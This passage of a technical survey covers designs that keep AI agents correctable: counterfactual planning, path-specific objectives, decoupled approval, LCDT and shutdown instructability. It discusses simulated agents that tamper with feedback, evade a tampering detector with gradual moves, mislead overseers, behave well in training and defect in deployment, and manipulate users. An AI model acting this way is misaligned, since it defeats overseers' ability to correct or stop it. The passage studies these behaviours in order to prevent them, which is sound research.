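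Armstrong and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning in a small simulated grid, taking the mother's answer as correct. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" and the agent knew this. The ordinary agent avoided asking, so its goal remained formally undecided, and it went for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 on the correct goal. The counterfactual agent went straight to the doctor's stethoscope and scored 0.9.

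This protection conflicts with letting people correct the agent as they go. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must decide a lot in advance. Designers must also define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for the agent to apply them.

### Planning in an edited model

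Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, makes the edit in the agent's planning model. The agent learns how the real world works, builds a deliberately inaccurate model of it, and takes the action in reality that works best in that model. If the agent has a stop button, pressing it does nothing in the planning model. The agent therefore has no direct reason to keep people away from the button, which still works in the real world. Holtman adds a time limit and a mechanism that stops the agent if the agent expects to achieve a suspiciously large amount, in case its abilities grow faster than people can react.

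Holtman also considers a terminal through which people can send the agent an improved reward function. Suppose the current function counts paperclips. An agent with an accurate planning model can make 10 paperclips, or it can use the time to enter a function that gives a reward of 10^10000 at the next step. It enters the new function, and it would fight anyone in its way even if it had only a 1 per cent chance of winning. In Holtman's edited model, the current reward function scores every future step, whatever is entered at the terminal, so the agent makes the paperclips. Holtman had earlier built an agent with exactly the same behaviour by adding compensating terms to its reward, but considers the edited model easier to understand.

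The edit removes only the direct incentive. An agent that wants paperclips might threaten people to make them help, and its threats would work better if it first blocked access to the stop button. It might also take the terminal apart for scrap metal, since the edit cuts off only the terminal's signal from the agent's rewards. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper scrap nearby. Another problem is that the people in the planning model have a terminal that doesn't work. In Holtman's earlier simulations they attacked the agent, much like the people in Taylor's example who turn to bombs when the stop button fails.

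### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, bring many of these designs into one framework. They divide the world into a robust state, which the agent may use freely to reach its goal, and a delicate state, which it should not use as a means. Three conditions determine where the method is needed and whether it is safe:

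- **Subtle:** it is hard to write a reward for this part of the world.
- **Manipulable:** an agent that acts on it deliberately can easily do harm.
- **Stable:** an agent that affects it without aiming to is unlikely to do harm.

A state is delicate if it is subtle and manipulable. A person's political opinions may be subtle because nobody can rank them, or because it would be wrong to build a ranking into a machine. Others are subtle because the law forbids the obvious reward, as with an asset's market price, or because the agent could disable the mechanism that enforces it.

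Removing the agent's incentive to manipulate a delicate state is enough to protect that state if it is stable, meaning that it can withstand accidental effects. Farquhar and colleagues compare stability to a safeguard that makes people type a file's name before deleting it, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. Their method removes the agent's reason to attack the state, though the agent might still affect it by accident. They suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable, since most people manage to think for themselves even though many others try to influence them.

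#### The formula

Let a be an action the agent is considering, ā a default action, and Z the delicate state. Z_ā is the value Z would have had if the agent had taken the default action. Apart from a constant that is the same for every action, the path-specific objective is

score(a) = E[U when the agent does a and Z takes the value Z_ā].

The calculation also assumes a policy for the agent's later actions. In the report example, the overseer's instruction is the delicate state and an honest report is the default. After an honest report, the overseer stops the agent half the time, and the formula keeps that probability whichever report the agent files:

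- honest report: 0.5 × 10 = 5
- misleading report: 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4

The agent tells the truth. The 4 also appeared in the test for an instrumental control incentive, and a path-specific objective makes that test's calculation the score the agent maximises. If the default were a misleading report, honesty would score 9 and misleading the overseer would score 8, so the agent would still be honest. As with the indifference methods, it is honest here only because the act of misleading the overseer itself lowers its score.

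The formula uses the overseer's likely reaction to the default action. So if the overseer would press the button under that action too, the agent turns down the bet that causal indifference accepts in Taylor's example.

Proposition 1 of Farquhar and colleagues covers a process with many steps, in which actions, the robust state and the delicate state can all affect what comes next. They delete every arrow from the agent's actions or the robust state to the later delicate state. This leaves no directed path from the action to the delicate state, so the test described earlier implies that an agent trained on the objective has no instrumental control incentive over the delicate state. They also prove that the formula above gives the right score for the edited diagram.

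The guarantee covers only what the designers declare delicate. If an agent could jam the stop button, doing so would affect its utility without changing the overseer's instruction, so the designers would have to declare the button delicate too. Farquhar and colleagues say that choosing what to protect is a complicated ethical decision.

#### Finding the default value

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate state would have developed:

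- **Policy baseline:** simulate what would happen under a default policy that the designers trust. This is the most principled method, but it needs a good simulation of the whole system.
- **State baseline:** write a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, without simulating any policy.
- **Fixed state:** assume that the delicate state stays as it is. This works if it normally changes little.

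The estimate must not depend on the agent's current action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

Experiments can't generally supply the correct value once effects extend beyond a single step. Suppose a website recommends an article that affects whether a reader returns tomorrow. Returning affects the reader's future clicks, which the objective should count, and their opinions, which it should hold at the default. To calculate the score, the designers need to combine the clicks of a reader who returned because of the article with the opinions the same reader would have had after the default article. The reader might not have returned after the default article. An experimenter can show the reader only one of the two articles that day, and so can't observe both results for the same person. Trials on large groups don't solve this, because they show how each result is distributed but not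 how the two go together in one person.

This difficulty arises whenever a variable that the action affects lies on both a permitted path and a forbidden one. Designers can work around it by using a simulator or by assuming how the unobserved results are related. A wrong assumption makes the score inaccurate, but doesn't restore the incentive to manipulate the overseer as long as the estimate is independent of the action.

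### Barging and recommending

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in two simulations. In the first, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path beside a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
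| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, person falls in the river | Reward 0, no change |

A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route, for a return of 10. Farquhar and colleagues also calculated a true score, which neither agent saw, that subtracts 11 for pushing the person. The standard agent's true score is −1. The path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if the person will stay on the path, so it expects to gain nothing by pushing them. It takes the long route, and its return and true score are both 1.

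The path-specific agent still responds to changes it didn't seek. When Farquhar and colleagues made it act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident, then deliberately took the shorter route. Its average return rose to 1.43, while its true score fell to 0.9. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, though an agent built this way has no reason to help the person out of the river.

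The second simulation used a content recommender from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who liked their recommendations visited more often, and all users grew more interested in whatever the system showed them. Designers could reasonably want such a system to win users' loyalty by serving them well, but not by changing their tastes. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust.

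In experiments with 100 random seeds per method, all three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in users' preferences, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Recommendations stayed about as accurate, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Preferences kept drifting, however. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more, because it showed people the same topics more often.

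Preferences are therefore not stable in this simulation. Farquhar and colleagues say that an example can prove a state unstable, but that proving stability seems hard and will always be a matter of degree. They consider harm caused as a side effect a serious limit on their method, and point out that earlier designs relied on stability without acknowledging it.

### Decoupled approval and other special cases

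The framework covers designs that look quite different. Everitt and colleagues had proposed learning a model of a person's preferences, freezing it, and using it to reward a recommender. Farquhar and colleagues class this as a path-specific objective with a fixed state. They class counterfactual reward functions as a policy baseline because these functions use the feedback people would have given under a safe policy.

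Another example is decoupled approval, a training method for agents that can tamper with their feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced it. At each step, the agent's policy independently samples two actions. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating. In the framework's terms, the delicate state is the mechanism that delivers the rating, and the default action is another sample from the agent's policy.

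Suppose a supervisor rates useful work at 2 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 5 to whatever rating the agent receives next. An agent rated on its own actions receives 5 for tampering and 2 for work, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the extra 5 goes to whichever action the agent happened to ask about. The rating is 7 if it asked about work and 5 if it asked about tampering, so work keeps its original 2-point lead.

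Uesato and colleagues prove that their method works when tampering shifts all ratings by the same amount, as it does here. They acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering don't do this. For example, the proof would not cover an agent that persuaded its supervisor to approve of persuasion in particular. The method also assumes that the supervisor can judge an action's long-term consequences, because the agent looks no further ahead than the next rating.

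They tested it in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks recorded the feedback, so the agent could change the feedback by pushing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
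| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval with policy gradients, which adjust the agent's policy directly, reduced tampering to the rate of an agent with nothing to gain from it. Much of the improvement came from looking only one step ahead, since ordinary approval, which also looks only one step ahead, had already cut tampering to 18 per cent.

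The detector's failure supports the objection that Soares and colleagues raised against penalties for deception. The detector had caught nearly all of an earlier agent's tampering, but an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

### When the agent's job is to inform someone

Ignoring effects that pass through a person removes an agent's motive to deceive them, but also any motive to teach them. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) shows both effects in two small games. In the first, an army is strong nine times out of ten. It defends or retreats, and an opponent sees this before deciding whether to attack. The army gains 2 if the opponent doesn't attack, and 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. An ordinary agent always defends, so a weak army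 looks strong. When Sahbane and colleagues removed the path from the army's choice to the opponent's, only the reward of 1 depended on the army's action, and it learned to be honest.

In the second game, an agent sees a number and sends a message to a player who has to guess the number. The agent usually gains when the player guesses correctly, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong guess. An ordinary agent lies in those cases, while a path-specific agent learns nothing, because its message can affect its reward only through the player. When that path is removed, every message gets the same score.

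Sahbane and colleagues got honest and useful messages in both games with a different method, called shielding. They started from a policy they knew to be honest and replaced it with a better one only if a program found no deception in the new policy. However, the program checked every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games. The method also requires a safe starting policy and a definition of deception.

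Overseers need information from agents, so designers would do better to cut only some of the paths through the overseer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) sorts these paths into trust and capture. An agent earns trust when its conduct affects the overseer's decision only through the overseer's accurate observation of that conduct. It captures the overseer when it gains by controlling what the overseer observes, independently of how it behaves. The paper cites path-specific objectives as a way to remove the incentive for capture. It adds that a causal diagram can classify a path but can't show whether the agent can use it or would benefit from doing so.

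The report example has no node for the quality of the work, so designers can't draw the distinction there. If they added one, they could let the agent gain when the overseer leaves it running because its work is good, while holding the effect of the report's wording at its default.

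## Deciding as if no other agent could be influenced

Designers who use a path-specific objective have to list everything the agent must not use as a means. If they leave out a bystander whose help would be useful, the agent still has a reason to manipulate that person. Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) replaces the list with a general rule. When an LCDT agent compares its options, it assumes that none of them will change what anyone else decides or what it will later decide itself.

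### Ruling out more than deception

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) starts from the difficulty of defining deception. A definition that covered every kind of deception would need a detailed account of what people want, and Shimi and Hubinger consider producing that account close to the whole problem of aligning an AI. Overseers might also be unable to apply the definition to an AI more capable than they are. For example, an AI that paints could probably find a picture to plagiarise more easily than anyone could detect the plagiarism.

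They therefore look for something broader than deception that is easier to define, and settle on myopia, a kind of short-sightedness. Deception usually involves behaving well now to gain something later, so an agent that doesn't plan ahead has little use for it. The simplest way to make an agent myopic is to limit how far ahead it plans, but nobody knows what limit would be long enough for the agent to be useful and too short for it to deceive people.

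Some researchers try to get long-range work from short-sighted models anyway. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) considers a model that cares only about results people can check soon after it answers. It proposes having the model predict what it will predict at the next step, and rewarding it according to that later prediction. Only the final step's reward depends on what happened.

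An LCDT agent can plan years ahead, provided that its plans don't work by changing what any agent decides. A commenter on the post thought "myopia" was a misleading name for this restriction, and a reply suggested "selective myopia" or "agent myopia".

### How an LCDT agent chooses

The method needs a causal model that marks which nodes are agents' decisions. People count as agents, and so do the agent's own future selves. The agent then takes four steps:

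1. It finds every path that follows the arrows from its present decision to another decision.
2. It deletes the last arrow on each of these paths.
3. It gives each decision it has cut off a fixed probability distribution. To do this it uses a prior, which is its estimate of how likely it is to choose each of its own options, and averages over them.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility in the edited model, as causal decision theory (CDT) would.

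Let D be the present decision, A another agent's decision, and π(d) the prior probability that the agent chooses d. Step 3 gives A the distribution

P′(A) = Σ π(d) × P(A | do(D = d)),

where the sum runs over all the agent's options. P′(A) is the same whichever option the agent is considering.

In the report example, the agent deletes the arrow from its report to the overseer's instruction. If its prior gives honest and misleading reports equal chances, the probability of a stop is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the scores are:

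- honest report: 0.7 × 10 = 7
- misleading report: 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6

The agent tells the truth. If the prior made an honest report certain, the honest report would score 5 and the misleading one 4, the same as under the path-specific objective with an honest default. If the prior made a misleading report certain, the scores would be 9 and 8. The honest report scores 1 higher in every case, so here too the agent is honest only because misleading the overseer takes effort.

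Because the agent deletes only the last arrow on each path, it still predicts its other effects correctly. For example, it expects its report to arrive on the overseer's desk but ignores the report's effect on the overseer's decision. It also still uses what it has already observed. If it sees the overseer reaching for the stop button, it turns down the bet in Taylor's example, because the overseer's movement is not an effect of the choice it is about to make.

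The agent edits its model only when it makes a decision. The rest of the time, it can learn from experience that its reports influence people. Shimi and Hubinger therefore expect an LCDT agent to understand the world about as well as any other agent.

They don't explain how to calculate the prior. This makes no difference in their test problems, but the prior matters when a result depends on both the agent's choice and another agent's decision. In one of their examples, an agent considers starting a paperclip factory that its future self would have to finish. Suppose starting costs 2 and a finished factory is worth 10. The agent starts if it thinks the chance that its future self will keep building is above 0.2, even though it assumes that starting won't raise that chance. An LCDT agent can therefore pursue a long plan if it already expects its future self to continue the work.

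A commenter suggested preventing this with a prior under which the agent expects to do nothing after its present choice. But the commenter worried that such an agent would also see no point in gathering information or thinking a problem through in stages.

### The test problems

Shimi and Hubinger compared LCDT with CDT on a set of small problems. Some test whether the agent can still do useful work, and others test whether it deceives anyone or tampers with itself. Two of the problems involve HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an idealised human who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on.

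| Problem | What the agent should do | CDT | LCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate a person once | Take the person's likeliest action | Does so | Does so |
| Imitate a person over several rounds | Match the person each time | Fails on purpose in the early rounds | Matches |
| Win approval from a formula | Take the approved action | Does so | Does so |
| Win approval from a person | Take the approved action | Does so | Is indifferent |
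| Imitate HCH | Give HCH's answer | Does so | Does so |
| Imitate HCH, with the option of altering the model of HCH | Leave the model alone | Alters it | Leaves it alone |
| Training and deployment | Defect every time | Defects sometimes | Defects every time |

In the simplest problem, a person takes one action with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4, and the agent scores 1 if it takes the same action as the person. The agent's choice doesn't affect the person's, so an LCDT agent has no arrow to delete. Like a CDT agent, it takes the more likely action and expects a score of 0.75.

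In the version with several rounds, the agent knows what the person will do in every round except the last. In the last round the person acts at random, unless the agent has got every earlier round wrong, in which case the person copies the agent. Suppose there are five rounds, and a match earns 1 in each of the first four and 20 in the last. An agent that matches the person in the first four rounds expects 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 14, while one that fails all four gets 20, so the CDT agent fails on purpose. The LCDT agent assumes that its earlier answers won't affect what the person does in the last round, so it sees no gain in failing and matches the person all four times.

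The approval problems show a drawback of this protection. In these problems, the agent chooses between two actions and scores 1 for the one a person wants. The LCDT agent chooses correctly if a formula compares its action with the person's wish. But if the person looks at the action and then gives the score, the agent deletes the arrow from its action to the person, so it expects the same score whatever it does.

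In some versions of these problems, the agent can first choose which algorithm it will use later. An LCDT agent assumes that this choice won't affect its later decisions, so it sees no reason to change its algorithm. Shimi and Hubinger assume that it will then do whatever takes the least effort, which is to keep its current algorithm. A CDT agent usually has no reason to change its algorithm either, since it would make the best choice later anyway.

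The exception is an agent that imitates its own internal model of HCH and can edit that model. If the model gives its most common answer three times out of four, the agent can raise its expected score from 0.75 to 1 by making the model always give the same answer. A CDT agent does this, but an LCDT agent assumes that it can't influence the people simulated in the model, so it leaves them as they are.

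### Training and deployment

Another problem models an agent that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave once deployed. The agent goes through N training steps, which an overseer watches, and then M deployment steps, which nobody watches. It can't tell the steps apart or remember how many it has passed, and at each one it cooperates or defects. It gets a payoff of 1 and has to stop if it defects in training, a payoff of 4 if it defects in deployment, and 0 if it always cooperates.

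Suppose there is one step of each kind, and the agent defects with probability p at each. Its expected payoff is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × p × 4 = 5p − 4p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 5/8, where it is about 1.56, compared with 1 if the agent always defects. A CDT agent that can control only its present action and treats its behaviour at the other step as fixed arrives at the same probability. At exactly p = 5/8, cooperating and defecting have the same expected payoff, so the agent has no reason to deviate.

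Shimi and Hubinger instead give 1/3 as the usual answer for this case, but that is the answer to the older problem on which they based theirs. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, discuss a driver who comes to two identical exits and can't remember whether he has already passed one. *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a forum post, lists the payoffs as 0 for the first exit, 4 for the second and 1 for driving past both. If the driver continues at each exit with probability c, his expected payoff is c² + 4c(1 − c), which is highest at c = 2/3, so he should take each exit with probability 1/3. In Shimi and Hubinger's version, exiting early (by defecting in training) is worth 1 and never exiting is worth 0, so the best probability of exiting is higher than 1/3.

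The higher figure still supports their argument, because an agent that defects with probability 5/8 gets through training three times in eight. With these payoffs, the probability falls when deployment steps greatly outnumber training steps, although they suggest it might approach 1. More deployment steps give the agent more chances to defect unobserved, so it can be more cautious at each one. With one training step and ten deployment steps, the best p is about 0.24, and the agent gets through training about three times in four.

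An LCDT agent defects every time. At a training step, its payoff depends on the overseer, whom it assumes it can't influence, so it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. At the deployment step, defecting is worth 4 more. The agent doesn't know which step it has reached, but even a 1 per cent chance of being in deployment makes defecting worth 0.04 more on average.

Shimi and Hubinger want this result because the agent in the problem has a bad goal, and an agent that always defects reveals its goal while people can still correct it. As Hubinger explained in the comments, LCDT is meant to ensure that an agent defects in deployment if and only if it defects in training, so that overseers can adjust it until it behaves well and then trust what they see. It isn't meant to give the agent good goals, and it doesn't provide a way to correct a bad goal once overseers have found it.

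Shimi and Hubinger also tried and rejected several variants of the rule. LCDT[N] lets the agent's influence pass through N decisions before cutting it off, so LCDT[0] is LCDT, and the rule approaches CDT as N grows. Even LCDT[1] deceives people in the repeated imitation problem, doesn't always defect in training, and changes its own algorithm in almost every problem that allows it. Symmetric CDT assumes that no agent can influence any other, which makes it useless for predicting HCH, whose members have to learn from each other's answers. Nash LCDT cuts the same arrows as LCDT, then assumes the other agents will do whatever is worst for it. In several problems this makes it indifferent between its options, because it expects to do badly whatever it chooses. Nash CDT also lets the hostile agents see and respond to what the agent does, which causes the same trouble or worse.

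### What the agent can no longer do

Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that an LCDT agent can't ask a person to open a door, because it assumes that asking won't change what the person does. It likewise has no reason to warn people of danger or teach them anything. Overseers also can't train it by grading its work, since it expects the same grade whatever it does.

In a comment on the post, Holtman considered how LCDT would affect reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a reward it receives over many steps. If a person provides the reward, every policy looks equally good to an LCDT agent, so the agent is useless as a tool. If a sensor provides the reward and the agent's model doesn't treat the sensor as an agent, LCDT may work very well. The agent can pursue its reward through machines and materials, and has less reason to trick bystanders into helping it.

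The protection works only if the model marks every agent as an agent. It also doesn't stop the agent from harming people as a side effect or from rewiring the buttons they are about to press. Commenters doubted that a capable agent would keep to the rule, or that it could plan well with a model in which someone can keep flying a kite the agent has just burned.

### Using the agent as a simulator

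Shimi and Hubinger respond to these limits by proposing a job that doesn't require the agent to influence anyone. The agent would work out how HCH would answer a question and give that answer. A person in HCH could split a hard question into parts, pass each part to a copy of themselves who could do the same, and combine the answers, so HCH might be able to answer questions that no single person could.

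In a later post, *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), Hubinger explains that running HCH directly would be far too inefficient. An LCDT agent would look for a way to predict HCH's answers with less computation. The agent's score depends on how closely its output matches HCH's, and it assumes that it can't change HCH's output, so it can score well only by changing its own.

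The agent's output could still be a plan for the distant future. If HCH would propose one, the agent has to think through the plan's consequences to reproduce it. According to Hubinger, the agent does this reasoning only to match HCH's answer, so it has no reason of its own to deceive anyone. Shimi and Hubinger also expect the agent's model of HCH to be easier to understand than a neural network trained to give the same answers. A commenter replied that the agent only has to run its model, which could be just as opaque as the network.

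#### Whether the simulation would be safe

The same critic, Joe Collman, objected that the proposal moves most problems, especially deception, into the simulation, because an accurate imitation of a deceptive process would itself be deceptive. Hubinger agrees and says that designers should therefore choose a process that isn't deceptive. He considers HCH safe in this respect, but Holtman, another contributor to the discussion of LCDT, was less convinced. He added that if the agent's model of a person contained errors, HCH might amplify them, because each simulated person relies on the answers of others.

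Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, raised a broader objection in the comments on Hubinger's later post. Suppose people want an AI to design tiny machines that will work together over several days. Some part of the system has to reason about what will happen over those days, and Yudkowsky argues that it doesn't matter whether that part is called myopic. Another commenter, trying to reconstruct Yudkowsky's view, argued that planning and deception both come from reasoning about consequences, so an imitation good enough to keep the useful planning would also keep the deception, and a cruder one would lose both.

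Hubinger's answer depends on finding a process that plans well without aiming to deceive, so that no deception has to be filtered out. Hubinger concedes that HCH is probably too weak for the most demanding tasks, and suggests giving the agent a more powerful goal. For example, the agent could look for the hypothesis with the highest score, where the score is the prior probability HCH assigns to the hypothesis multiplied by how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence. Hubinger treats LCDT as a proof of concept that an agent can aim only to imitate, and doesn't expect the final design to look much like it. LCDT requires a definition of "agent", and Hubinger thinks a simpler rule probably exists.

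#### Whether the agent could run the simulation

Collman also asked how an LCDT agent could improve its own simulation. An accurate simulation of people would probably contain parts that count as agents. If a change to the simulation would alter the final answer partly through those parts, the LCDT agent ignores that part of the effect and misjudges the change.

Hubinger called this a real concern and hoped that the agent could predict what people would say without running anything that counts as an agent. Collman doubted this was possible. A program that gives the same response as a person to every input seems to be an agent by any test based on behaviour, even if none of its parts is one. If designers exempted it because its parts were not agents, the agent could exempt real people for the same reason.

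### Cutting the last link or the first

Holtman's comment also places LCDT among the counterfactual planning designs, because an LCDT agent plans in an edited model. Holtman's own designs change how the model represents the agent's software, while LCDT changes how the model represents other agents' responses. In causal influence diagram terms, LCDT removes the agent's instrumental control incentive on other agents' decisions.

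Holtman compares LCDT with a counterfactual oracle. An ordinary answer affects the world through a chain:

answer → what people read → what people decide → outcome

The counterfactual oracle breaks the first link by answering as if no one will see its answer. LCDT breaks the last link before the human decision, because the agent expects people to read its answer but assumes that reading it won't change what they decide.

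A counterfactual oracle and an LCDT agent can give different answers to the same question. In the forecasting test from *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, a company's profit is 6 if nobody reads the forecast, and 4.2 plus 60 per cent of the forecast if its managers read it. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6. The LCDT agent assumes that the managers will respond to whatever forecast it was likely to give. If it expected to forecast 6, it predicts a profit of 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 and reports that figure.

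The agent's next forecast depends on whether it updates its prior. If it now expects to forecast 7.8 for such companies, its next forecast is 4.2 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. Repeated updates move its forecasts towards the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5, even though the agent never tries to influence anyone. With a prior fixed at 6, it would keep forecasting 7.8.

Holtman points out that Shimi and Hubinger's definition doesn't specify whether the prior may depend on earlier events. Designers could treat this as an adjustable setting, accepting some influence on people in return for better predictions.

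Holtman's own example is an agent taking shots at a goalkeeper who has learned from its earlier shots. The agent is better at kicking to the left, so its prior assigns a high probability to kicking left. It therefore expects the goalkeeper to dive left, and may kick right to exploit this. Holtman considers this a form of deception, and suggests a random prior, which would remove the advantage of surprising the goalkeeper. A commenter replied that the shot isn't deceptive because it openly shows what the agent wants.

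Holtman concluded that LCDT is a useful but imperfect way to suppress deception, and no better than limiting how far ahead an agent plans or sharply reducing the weight it gives to later rewards.

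## Requiring that the overseer stay informed

Neither an LCDT agent nor an agent that is indifferent to the stop instruction has a reason to keep its overseer informed. Carey and Everitt point out that safety also depends on the overseer giving the right instruction, and removing the agent's motive to interfere doesn't ensure that it will.

Suppose that in the report example the overseer gains 1 from each good run and loses 2 from each bad one, and that half of all runs go bad. After an honest report, the overseer stops every bad run and expects 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 per run. After a misleading report, four out of five bad runs continue, and the overseer expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.3 per run. The agent obeys every stop instruction in both cases, but after a misleading report the overseer can't tell when to give one.

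### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt set requirements on what the agent does and what the overseer is able to do, not on the agent's motives. As before, H = 0 is the instruction to stop. S = 0 means the agent and all its subagents have shut down. U is the overseer's utility, with 0 as neutral, and U_{S=0} is the utility the overseer would have had if the agent had shut down.

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If anything sets the instruction to "stop", the agent is certain to shut down.
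- **Vigilance:** if E[U | what the overseer knows] < E[U_{S=0} | what the overseer knows], then H = 0. This puts the earlier definition of a vigilant overseer into symbols.
- **Caution:** E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down does the overseer no harm in expectation.

A policy is shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and keeps the overseer vigilant with probability 1. A weaker version requires the agent to obey only the stop instructions the overseer actually gives. Utility indifference can provide only this weaker version, by Proposition 16.

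Caution rules out cases in which the agent does harm even though the overseer is vigilant and the agent is obedient. Suppose an agent has taken over a town's power supply, so that letting it continue would leave the overseer 5 units worse off and shutting it down would leave them 10 units worse off. A vigilant overseer would let it run, and the agent could be obedient because the overseer would never tell it to stop.

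Carey and Everitt illustrate the definitions with a chatbot whose designers trained it to keep people talking. Carey writes the model out in full. A user is equally likely to value the conversation (L = 1) or not (L = 0). If the chatbot leaves the user alone, the user asks it to stop exactly when L = 0. If it manipulates the user, the request flips, so the user asks it to stop exactly when L = 1. The user gets 1 from a conversation they value, −1 from one they don't, and 0 if the chatbot shuts down. The chatbot chooses whether to manipulate, and whether to obey the request or do the opposite:

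| Policy | Obedient | User vigilant | User's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| Respect and invert | No | Yes | −0.5 |
| Manipulate and obey | Yes | No | −0.5 |
| Manipulate and invert | No | Yes | 0.5 |

Only the respect-and-obey policy is shutdown instructable. The manipulate-and-invert policy fails because it is not obedient. Under it, the chatbot infers what the user really wants from the distorted request, so it continues and stops at the right times and benefits the user just as much. The user even counts as vigilant, because the formal definition of vigilance depends on what the chatbot will actually do, and this chatbot never continues when it should stop.

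### Why the requirements protect the overseer

Proposition 6 states that a shutdown instructable policy is beneficial, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. To prove it, Carey and Everitt sort everything the overseer might know when deciding into two groups. In some situations, continuing would be worse in expectation than shutting down. There a vigilant overseer asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the overseer gets exactly what a shutdown provides. In every other situation, the agent's behaviour is at least as good for the overseer as a shutdown, simply because of how the situations were sorted. Averaging over both groups gives

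E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0,

where the last step is caution.

The proof does not use the agent's goal, so the result holds even if that goal is badly mistaken. But the result guarantees little beyond safety, because even an overseer who always asks for shutdown counts as vigilant.

### When the overseer changes their mind

If the manipulate-and-invert chatbot serves its user as well as the obedient one does, the reason to insist on obedience is not obvious. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever it needs to, with or without an instruction. A policy that is both cautious and shutdown aligned is also beneficial, and has the practical advantage that nobody has to watch the agent all the time.

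The difference appears when the user's preferences change. Suppose the user comes to resent being ignored, and loses 1 whenever the chatbot continues after being asked to stop, even during a conversation they would otherwise have valued. The manipulate-and-invert chatbot does this half the time, so the user now expects −0.5 and would be better off if it shut down. With the respect-and-obey chatbot, the user still expects 0.5.

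AI safety researcher Alexander Turner suggested that the reason to want corrigible agents is that they don't obstruct people who change their minds, and fellow researcher Michael Dennis conjectured that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve this. Carey and Everitt made the idea precise. They considered a set of possible changes, each of which replaces the overseer's utility function and the overseer's way of deciding when to ask for shutdown. A policy is non-obstructive if, after each change, the overseer is at least as well off as if the agent had shut down. A change preserves vigilance if a vigilant overseer remains vigilant after it.

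By Theorem 14, a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. The forward direction follows from the argument for Proposition 6. The overseer's utility comes after the shutdown in the causal order, so changing it can't affect whether the agent shuts down. Changing when the overseer gives instructions doesn't affect obedience either, because do(H = 0) sets the instruction whatever the overseer would have chosen. The agent therefore stays obedient and the overseer stays vigilant by assumption, so E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].

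For the other direction, suppose the agent would disobey in some situation. Carey and Everitt construct an overseer who would ask for shutdown in exactly that situation and would suffer a huge loss if ignored. For a lapse of vigilance, they construct an overseer for whom continuing during the lapse would be a disaster. They can make the loss arbitrarily large, so even a very rare lapse leaves some possible overseer worse off than a shutdown would. The definition therefore requires obedience and vigilance with probability 1.

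The theorem doesn't cover an overseer who starts paying less attention after changing their mind. Non-obstruction also doesn't require caution, so an agent that has made itself indispensable can still satisfy it.

### Manipulation that the definition permits

The requirements prevent the agent from threatening the overseer, deceiving them, or withholding information to avoid a necessary shutdown. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the agent could still manipulate the overseer's mood, their preferences, or their instructions about anything except shutdown, as long as it does enough good that a vigilant overseer would still want it to continue. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. It might even manipulate the overseer into being vigilant.

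Soares and colleagues' second criterion for a corrigible agent forbids it from trying to manipulate its overseer, whereas shutdown instructability concerns only the agent's behaviour and its results. Carey and Everitt see this as an advantage, because people can test behaviour without looking inside the agent or assuming that it maximises a utility function. It also means that instructability depends on both the agent and the overseer, so an agent that keeps an expert vigilant may fail to do so for a novice.

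### Writing the requirements into the agent

Since neither indifference method ensures vigilance by itself, Carey and Everitt propose imposing the definition directly. The agent maximises E[R], where R is whatever task the designers have in mind, subject to three constraints:

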